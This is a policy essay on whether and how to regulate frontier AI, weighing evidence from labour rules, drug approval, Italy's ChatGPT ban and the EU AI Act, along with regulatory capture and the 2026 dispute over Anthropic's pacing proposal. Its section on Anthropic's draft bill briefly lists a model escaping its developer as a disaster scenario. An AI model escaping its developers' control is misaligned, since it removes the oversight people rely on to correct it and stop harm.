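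Suppose a firm with 49 employees could develop a better pump but would need three more people to sell it. If the pump would earn €40,000 a year and the rules for larger firms would cost €50,000, the firm is better off not developing it. The rules would hardly matter if the pump earned €500,000. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern in patents, where the rules reduced minor improvements but not radical inventions. They estimate that the rules lower innovation in France by about 5.4%, a loss equivalent to a 2.2% cut in everyone's consumption. Four fifths of the loss comes from firms innovating less, and most of the rest from there being more small firms and fewer new ones.

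These are model estimates, but the drop just below the threshold is visible in the raw data, so this is stronger evidence than the app study. It covers only the costs of the rules. Aghion and colleagues wrote that the rules could still be worth having if people value job security highly enough.

AI laws have thresholds too. Most of California's SB 53 begins to apply at $500 million in revenue, so a developer that expects $490 million has a reason to stay under that amount. A developer planning a European model could stop training just short of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI and Anthropic are much too large to do this, so the effect would fall on the companies trying to catch up with them.

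### Medicines after 1962

American drug law is the closest precedent for prior approval of AI models. A 1938 law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and gave the agency at most 180 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof that a drug worked, removed the deadline and gave the agency control over human trials. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law.

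Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, drugs with a single active formula that nobody had sold before. The annual average fell from 41.5 in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 US drug law, he fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He concluded that the law explained the whole drop and harmed patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases would.

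The estimated loss of new drugs depends on how many would have been introduced without the law. The number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed.

| Assumed number of new drugs a year without the law | Implied loss, given 16.1 a year in 1963–70 |
|---|---|
| 63 (the 1959 peak) | 74% |
| 41 (Peltzman's prediction) | 61% |
| 27 (the low point just before the law) | 40% |

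Peltzman's prediction extrapolates eight years ahead from only 15 observations, but a comparison with Britain, where the law was different, gives it some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a 54% fall in the ratio. Even the lowest figure in the table is a substantial loss, and few economists now doubt that the law reduced the number of new drugs.

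Whether patients were worse off is more disputed. When the FDA had experts review the drugs it had approved before 1962, it found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, so many of the drugs that the law kept off the market may also have been useless. But Peltzman had concluded that patients wasted little money on useless drugs before the law because doctors soon stopped prescribing them, and expert ratings of the drugs gave him the same result. His article left out the law's effects on safety, however, which he treated in a separate study. According to an essay on the Cato Institute's website, policy experts gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly reception".

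Later work has mostly supported the view that faster approval helps patients. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan examined a 2017 law that made it easier to sell generic drugs, cheap copies of existing medicines. Easier copying somewhat discouraged the invention of new drugs, but patients gained more from lower prices than they lost. He also found that the accelerated approval of COVID vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The vaccines were a gain for both innovation and patients, but the generics show that a rule protecting inventors from competition can increase invention and still leave patients worse off.

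A few researchers have measured the harm as well as the delay. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner and lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. Much of this gain came from better staffing, so slow approval is partly a choice about budgets.

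In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers (2022) studied types of medical device that the FDA had moved into a less strict category. Companies then developed more and better devices of these types than of comparable types that stayed under strict rules, and small firms gained the most. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase. When the FDA dropped approval for some devices altogether, harmful incidents became less frequent. Rogers thinks companies took more care because they had more to fear from lawsuits without the protection of official approval.

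This is some of the best evidence for opponents who prefer liability to prior approval. Its relevance to AI is limited because the FDA chose to relax the rules for devices it already understood well and considered fairly safe, and because a device maker can usually afford to compensate the patients it injures.

### Rules that prompt invention

Some rules lead companies to invent things they would not otherwise have developed. The Harvard economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules do this by pushing companies to find waste they had overlooked. Economists distinguish a weak version of his hypothesis, that rules cause some innovation, from a strong version, that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying.

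The weak version has held up well. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that American industries that spent 1% more on complying with pollution rules later spent about 0.15% more on research, though they did not obtain more patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) found that the EU's carbon market, which makes large polluters hold a permit for each tonne they emit, raised those companies' patenting of low-carbon technology by up to 10%, with no fall in their other patents. The strong version has less support. Ambec and colleagues (2013) reviewed 20 years of research and found mixed evidence on whether companies end up better off. A meta-analysis of 103 studies by Cohen and Tubb (2018) found that most estimates of the effect on competitiveness were not statistically significant.

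Bornstein and Bedi (2026) apply Porter's idea to AI in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. They argue that American limits on chip exports forced Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently, which let DeepSeek match leading models at a fraction of the cost. They use this to support a permit scheme, modelled on carbon markets, that would reward companies for using less computation. This is plausible, but DeepSeek's success doesn't show what it would have built with more chips. Developers everywhere had reasons to cut computing costs, and Bornstein and Bedi don't compare DeepSeek with a developer that faced no restrictions.

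The hypothesis supports Amodei's preference for blocking models that lack matching safeguards rather than capping the computing power spent on capabilities research. A cap would give companies a reason to use computing power more efficiently, which would produce more capable models rather than safer ones.

Safety rules can also help a market grow when customers can't judge safety themselves. From January 1998, Los Angeles County made restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores improved and that revenue at restaurants with an A grade rose by about 6%. They also reported fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Ho and colleagues (2019) traced most of that fall to the end of a regional salmonella outbreak, so the health benefit remains in doubt. Similarly, a company that considers an AI agent too risky to buy might buy one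 that an independent auditor had approved, if the audit actually measured safety.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an immediate restriction on ChatGPT for suspected breaches of the GDPR, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data for training. Because the ban was sudden and applied only in Italy, researchers could study its effects by comparing Italians with similar people in neighbouring countries.

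David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose sharply, as did use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. The loss therefore lasted about as long as people needed to get around the ban.

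The next year the same researchers repeated the analysis with more than 36,000 users and got different results. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced slightly more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. Because the results differed so much between samples, neither analysis is a firm basis for policy. GitHub's coding assistant also remained available in Italy throughout the ban, and ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people had built their work around it.

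Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies with more to gain from generative AI returned about 9% less during the ban than shares in those with less to gain. That is a very large effect for one month without one chatbot. Investors may have been pricing in the risk that Italy would go on to restrict AI more broadly. If so, sudden and unpredictable intervention is expensive. The Commerce Department's 90-minute notice to Anthropic in June 2026 was a similar kind of intervention.

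### The price of the AI Act

In 2021, when the EU AI Act was still a draft, the European Commission estimated that an average high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, would cost €170,000 to develop. Complying with the Act would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9% of the development cost. A company without a quality management system would also have to set one up, for €193,000 to €330,000.

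The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, gave a far higher figure. Its report *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank whose figures Mueller had used, objected that their highest estimate, an extra cost of 17%, applied only to high-risk systems whose makers had done none of the required work beforehand. They expected 5 to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If 10% were, the extra cost would average 1.7% across all AI investment, about a tenth of what Mueller's figure implies.

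Neither estimate has had a real test. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Mueller's five years therefore ended before the main costs could arise.

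But a law can deter people before it applies. In Janßen and colleagues' model of apps, developers stop launching products as soon as they expect the new costs, because a product has to earn its money back over several years. In a survey of 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, half expected the Act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. Surveys of intentions usually overstate how many people will act, and the start-ups had an interest in sounding worried while the law was under negotiation. The delay also burdens start-ups, which must now plan for rules that lawmakers have already changed once.

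Europeans have waited longer than others for several AI products, and opponents of the AI Act often blame it. The dates suggest other causes.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Likely reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Spring 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy dispute over training on users' posts |
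| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Unclear; Britain waited too |

All of these products reached Europe before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Privacy law and the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open up to competitors, explain the delays better than the AI Act does. Companies can also use delays to put pressure on regulators, so their explanations deserve some doubt. Users waited between two months and a year and a half, which is a real loss but much less than losing a generation of products. Some other products never came. Since September 2024, Meta's licences for its open models that handle images have excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

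### What became of the warnings

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened several European offices, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral also signed, while Meta refused.

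Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, warned in 2023 that the EU AI Act could kill the company. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. But Mistral and the French government had lobbied hard, and the final law treated open models more gently than earlier drafts, so the funding doesn't show whether his warning about those drafts was right. Mistral might also have raised more money without the Act.

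In California, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so Kwon's prediction was never tested. A milder law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. Both released new flagship models in 2026. They delayed or withheld others because of their own incidents and precautions or, in June, because the federal government intervened. SB 53 doesn't seem to have delayed any major model.

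That is what one would expect from a law that mainly requires companies to publish documents, many of which they already wrote. It gives little idea of what a 60- to 90-day waiting period would do. SB 53's benefits are just as hard to see. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face probably did not count, and the public learned of it from the victim.

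Evidence on why companies abandon AI projects suggests that law matters mainly after something has gone wrong. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 91 publicly reported cases of organisations abandoning an AI system. Legal or regulatory concerns played a part in about 40% of them. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects, most of which had never reached users. Only one of the 12 involved legal concerns, and that project also had every other kind of problem. Most failed because the data were poor, the model performed badly or the money ran out.

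The two samples differ because systems enter a public database of AI incidents when somebody complains, and complaints attract lawyers. Twelve projects are also far too few for a reliable percentage, and neither sample includes ideas that people dropped before proposing them because they assumed the law would be an obstacle. The survey is still evidence against the belief that law is the usual reason AI projects stop.

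### From app makers to frontier developers

Most of this research concerns small firms and general duties, such as keeping records and obtaining consent. A legal bill of €300,000 can put a two-person start-up out of business, but a frontier developer spends more than that on computing in about an hour of a large training run. Laws that burden small firms most can therefore strengthen large ones, and the direct cost of paperwork would not noticeably slow OpenAI or Google. Delay is the burden that matters for them, and the best evidence on its effects comes from medicines.

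In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited 7.2 months, or about a third, longer than the company that followed it. The first company had to wait while the agency worked out what to ask for. Frontier AI developers would nearly always be first. An AI agency would be new, its tests would change with each generation of models, and the waiting period in Amodei's plan would be a minimum that officials could extend. If the experience with devices is a guide, clear criteria and enough expert staff would reduce the burden of his plan more than a shorter waiting period would.

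The French results may not carry over to Amodei's waiting period at all. Labour rules cost a firm about the same whether its invention is large or small, so they deter the small ones. The waiting period would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would delay the biggest advances but not minor improvements. A developer might respond by releasing more small upgrades, the reverse of what happened in France. Economists have little evidence on rules of this kind.

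The drug studies carry over better, but a frontier model has more uses than a single drug. A drug treats one or a few diseases, and a patient waiting for it may have another drug to take. Thousands of companies may build on one model, so delaying it delays their products too. But most of those companies could continue with slightly worse tools, because the previous model stays on sale and a competitor usually has a similar one.

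The largest gap in this evidence is that most of the studies leave out the benefits of regulation. The GDPR studies measured lost apps and lost deals but put no value on the privacy people gained. Aghion and colleagues did not value job security, and Peltzman set safety aside. Philipson and Rogers did count the harm from quicker or looser approval, and found that the benefits outweighed it. But that harm came soon, fell on identifiable patients and stopped when the maker withdrew the product.

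Rare disasters would not show up in this kind of research. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Over five years, the chance of no catastrophe is 90% without the rule and 95% with it. An economist studying those five years would most likely see no catastrophe either way, and would record the rule's costs but no prevented catastrophe.

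## Would the rules favour the largest companies or the state?

When a large company asks the government to regulate its industry, economists want to know what it would gain. George Stigler's classic answer, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), was that industries usually acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can fix prices or keep out new competitors, which firms cannot legally do themselves. The gains go to a few firms, which therefore have good reason to pay for lobbyists, while the costs are spread across millions of customers who each lose too little to notice. This can happen without bribery, because officials regularly meet established firms and rely on them for information, but have no such contact with people whose companies never got started.

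One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new long-distance airline start since 1938. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, cites the board to argue against Amodei. The airlines' later history is less helpful to opponents of regulation. Congress lifted most of the controls in 1978, and Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that many of the industries the federal government deregulated in that period ended up with only a few large sellers.

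A rule can also protect both consumers and large companies. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), from the partisan newsletter Malone News, describes how Congress passed a meat inspection law in 1906 after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public. The big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for it, and they won. The Treasury kept paying the inspectors, and the public got inspected meat, while the rules reached more of the big meatpackers' smaller competitors.

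### Ten million dollars a year

Suppose a law makes every AI company spend $10 million a year on auditors, lawyers and security staff, and that each would otherwise make a profit of 10% of its revenue.

| Yearly revenue | The $10 million as a share of revenue | Profit before the law | Profit after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | $5 million | A loss of $5 million |
| $500 million | 2% | $50 million | $40 million |
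| $50 billion | 0.02% | $5 billion | $4.99 billion |

The law ruins the smallest company, while the largest barely notices it. The largest may even gain. At a 10% profit margin it recovers the whole $10 million if the law saves it $100 million in sales that new competitors would have taken, which is 0.2% of its revenue. Anthropic is larger still. Its sales had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

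A delay costs companies the sales they would have made in the meantime. If a new model would add 10% to a company's revenue, a 60-day delay costs about 1.6% of a year's revenue and a 90-day delay about 2.5%, whatever the company's size. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, that is between $820 million and $1.2 billion, roughly a hundred times the cost of the audits. Stigler's argument therefore applies better to paperwork than to Amodei's waiting period.

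### A queue at the motor-vehicle office

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing. He said the company had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress was so slow, and that simple rules with thresholds could help start-ups too.

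By August 2026 Sacks was calling Amodei's idea of federal testing "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted, Kahn reports, that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and that only Anthropic could easily comply with strict rules, which would remove competition from start-ups and open models. Sacks said Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". He also criticised Hassabis's industry body. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), from a site that reposts commentary, quotes him calling the "self" in "self-regulatory" a "total fig leaf" for a new agency that would approve models before release.

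Whether a queue forms depends on how many models the rule covers. If five developers each submit four models a year and each test takes 30 days, the agency must do 600 days of testing a year. Two teams could manage that, but a single team would fall about eight models further behind every year. If the rule covered 200 models, the agency would need 17 teams. Developers also release models in bunches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so even a well-staffed agency would sometimes keep companies waiting.

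Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, responds to Sacks by pointing to San Francisco's restaurants. The city has more than 3,000 of them, even though they must follow many rules that large chains probably find easier to comply with. Kahn adds that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. The restaurant example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but far fewer companies can afford to build a frontier model than to open a restaurant, so losing even one AI developer because of the rules would matter more.

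### Three replies to the charge

The most direct reply is to exempt small firms. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. The company in the table with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing. Amodei says Anthropic tries very hard to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage.

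An exemption of this kind would not help a newcomer that wants to reach the frontier. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that had raised enough to spend $1.2 billion a year on research would have to comply. The $10 million would be 20% of its revenue but less than 1% of its research budget, so the audits would probably not stop it. The price of computing is a much higher barrier, and Amodei accepts that it tends to concentrate economic power. The law professor Daryl Lim makes a similar point about existing markets in *Polyphonic AI Regulation*, which describes how a few companies control the computing power and data that others need, and how partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI point towards an oligopoly. A few companies could therefore dominate AI without any help from regulators.

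Supporters of Anthropic also point to its six-week delay, arguing that a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to start with itself. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will join them. These are real sacrifices, but some of the work also serves the business, because better protection of the model's parameters helps prevent theft of Anthropic's most valuable product.

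The delay doesn't settle the question of motive. A company being careful would want a law to hold Google back in the meantime, whether it sincerely feared the race or only wanted to keep its lead. Dave Karpf, who often analyses technology executives' manifestos, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he does not want Amodei to decide how to slow it.

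The third reply is that many people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success, such as Karpf, also want rules. Critics question how independent some of these people are. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, resigned with a warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Townhall says that the first accounts to spread his message belonged to people whose groups get money through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. It adds that the foundation of another investor, Dustin Moskovitz, once gave Coxon a scholarship. These links may help explain why so many people heard the warning, but they don't show that it was false. Some of the people who are most afraid of AI want to halt its development, which would cost Anthropic's investors a lot of money. The Americans who told AP-NORC's pollsters that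 AI was moving too fast were not paid to say so.

But sincere support doesn't rule out capture. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers liked the bans because legal sellers couldn't compete with them on Sundays. So it makes more sense to examine a proposed law's effects than to argue about its supporters' motives.

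### What Anthropic put in its own bill

The draft bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers is better evidence of its interests than its essays. Politico published a leaked copy in October. According to Baker Botts's summary, the draft would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

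Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of allowing it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

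These terms would favour large companies without burdening small ones. The largest developers would get a lenient national rule in place of stricter state laws on the same subjects. This fits Stigler's account of an industry designing its own regulation, although it is almost the opposite of the strict approval regime that Sacks warns about.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft only turned the June framework into legislative language and left out some of what the company wants, partly because its ideas on pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that companies circulate bills to show what they are asking for, so Anthropic seemed content with terms he considers unacceptable. In his November essay, Amodei asks for much more than the draft contains, including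 a federal minimum that states may exceed. The bill Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will be the best test of which document represents the company's position.

Anthropic's listing on the stock market gives it more to lose. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Hot Air reports, a 1% fall in its share price would cost its owners $15 billion, far more than any audit. As a public benefit corporation, it may weigh its mission against profit, but its new shareholders mostly bought shares to make money. Regulation could also help the share price. Townhall cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's listing documents would include the backlash against AI as a risk, and customers may be less hostile if they trust the regulator.

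People who oppose rules also have money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Andreessen's firm invests in companies that strict rules could hold back. When the government restricted new models in June, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. Other investors prefer clear rules. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

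Both camps are also paying for election campaigns. According to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), the industry's main political committee, Leading the Future, still has $30 million. Its opponent Public First Action, which gets substantial funding from Anthropic, wants to make AI a major issue in the 2028 elections. It also wants federal laws that, unlike Anthropic's draft bill, leave the states free to make their own rules.

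### Models that anyone can download

Thresholds can spare a start-up from paying for audits, but the start-up may still depend on a model from a company that the rules cover. Open-weight models are the hardest case because they spread creative ability more widely than rented models do, and nobody can recall them.

Open models are also one of the few checks on the largest companies. Lim cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained its open model on second-tier chips and still beat Meta's best on some benchmarks. The investor Kai-Fu Lee then had his company stop building its own models and customise DeepSeek's instead. He said Altman's biggest nightmare was a competitor whose product was free. But Lim warns that open models aren't a permanent remedy. The Federal Trade Commission has raised the concern that companies may release open models to attract users and then close them once those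 users depend on them.

Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. His capability thresholds could still leave little room for the most capable ones. A company that sells access to a model can filter requests and watch for misuse, whereas someone who downloads a model can remove its filters. If models above a threshold must have safeguards that match their capabilities, an open model could therefore fail where an identical closed one passed. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to closed models, would then have less competition.

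The difference in treatment would reflect a real difference in danger, since filters and withdrawal reduce misuse. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, a column from November 2023, sums up the view of critics of regulation by comparing AI to a newly invented hammer. Anyone may buy a hammer, and the law punishes people who hit others with it, because most people use hammers to build things. But a person with a hammer can only damage what is within reach, and police can usually find them, whereas criminals have used AI agents to steal sign-in tokens from dozens of organisations.

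In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes reversing Amodei's approach by requiring companies to publish the parameters of every model they offer to the public. He argues that this would really slow the industry down and require a sacrifice from Anthropic. It would make each new model less profitable, and so weaken the reason to race. But the law would not cover internal models, so a company could keep its best model for itself and use it to outcompete everyone else. The released models would also lack reliable protection against misuse.

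A waiting rule for open models might be a better compromise. Townhall puts the gap between the best closed models and Meta's open ones at about four months. The law could let a developer publish a model's parameters once closed models of similar ability had been on sale for a set period without a serious incident. Software makers could use that time to fix the flaws that such models find. Researchers and start-ups would get the model later but could then keep it permanently. However, a model without filters may do things that a filtered one never revealed, so testers would still have to examine the open version.

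### Eighteen days in June

Open models have another advantage, which became obvious in June 2026, when the US government cut off access to a closed one. The Trump administration was at first suspicious of companies that asked for rules. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that they might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By May 2026, officials were reconsidering because of a powerful new model.

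On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Because the company could not check its users' citizenship, it switched the models off for everybody.

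Sacks defended the government the next day, saying that it was up to Anthropic to act. By the end of the month the White House had also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and Sacks was warning that the country would abandon Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". OpenAI gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman accepted the need for extensive safety tests but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

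On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to deal with security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases, including those of future models. Neither Congress nor a court had set any of these terms.

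The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation". According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, the two professors criticise it as less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. The June episode fits all three complaints. Anthropic did not learn the specific reason from the letter, the parties settled the matter in private, and the policy changed twice in 18 days. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had warned that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme would amount to compulsory licensing. SmarterX reports that he wrote after June that events had proved him right.

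The best defence of the order is that officials may have needed to act quickly. If they had found that a foreign spy could use the model to attack a power grid, a process lasting months would have been too slow. But even in an emergency, the government can give the company its reasons in confidence, and the order can expire unless a judge extends it.

Users had few ways to protect themselves, because the government restricted the newest models of both leading American developers in the same month. Someone running an open model on her own computer would have kept access. Britain began assessing how losing access to American models would affect its economy and security, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn cites. The episode also weakens the argument that refusing to pass an AI law keeps the government out of AI, because the Commerce Department intervened without one, and no AI law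 limited what it could demand.

### Who checks the regulator?

Sacks expects far worse from a permanent agency. On a podcast on 7 November, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department whose officials would refuse to approve models until developers dealt with their concerns about disinformation and "dissonant thought". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes him as saying this would lead to a surveillance and censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence".

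Some politicians do want a powerful agency. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for one that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the homeland security secretary order companies to throttle or shut down AI products. Neither plan targets opinions, and El-Sayed's is about safety. But officials who can stop dangerous models could use that power to censor if they may decide for themselves what counts as dangerous, so the wording of the law matters more than what the agency is called.

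| Plan | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | What limits the officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Commerce Department | National security, without details | Private negotiation |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | The judge decides without deferring to the department |
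| Bipartisan Senate talks | The federal government | It considers the model unsafe | The company can go to federal court |
| Amodei's November principles | Government or a qualified agency | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safeguards | A defined administrative process |

Anthropic's draft looks like a reaction to the events of June. Hashim reads it as an attempt at self-protection by a company that a capricious executive branch has targeted. A court that owes the department no deference would protect companies well against a vindictive president, but it may be too slow to stop a dangerous model. Amodei's later principles leave officials more power, which is why Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials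 who could switch it off. That is slightly unfair, since Amodei asks for a defined process, though he leaves most of it for others to write.

A compromise would let an agency stop a model immediately for a short period, say 30 days, on written technical grounds, after which a judge would have to approve any extension. The law could limit those grounds to tested abilities, such as breaking into networks or helping to make a pathogen, and explicitly exclude a model's opinions. This would address much of Sacks's fear of censorship, but not his objection to queues. A determined government could also still pressure companies in private, as it did in June.

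Capture and state control can also reinforce each other, because a government can control three companies more easily than three hundred. Andreessen says Biden administration officials told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that he should not fund AI start-ups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats the story, which rests on his account alone, and he admits to paraphrasing part of it. Even if he misunderstood the officials, the arrangement he describes would suit both sides, because the companies would be protected from competitors and the government would have a few firms that owed it a favour.

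Model testers need to be independent of both the companies and the government. The federal testing body that Amodei suggests should set capability thresholds has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* describes it as open to industry influence. The testing body is also part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. METR is outside the government, but Sacks says it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Bolt. Congress could reduce both problems by paying several competing testers from a levy on the largest developers and assigning them to models at random, so that no company chose its examiner. A levy of 0.02% of revenue would raise $10 million from a company with $50 billion in revenue and $10,000 from one with $50 million. Finding enough qualified testers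 would be harder, because few people outside the companies have had the access needed to learn the job.

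## Would a country that slowed down fall behind its rivals?

An American law can slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not DeepSeek or Z.ai in China. Opponents of limits therefore argue that a country that restrains its own developers gives up sales, discoveries and military strength while developers elsewhere carry on and the danger remains. Companies racing each other face the same problem, but governments can make rules for companies, and no authority can do that for the United States and China.

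President Trump made this argument in September 2026, within days of Amodei's first essay on pacing. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he told reporters the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories need their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

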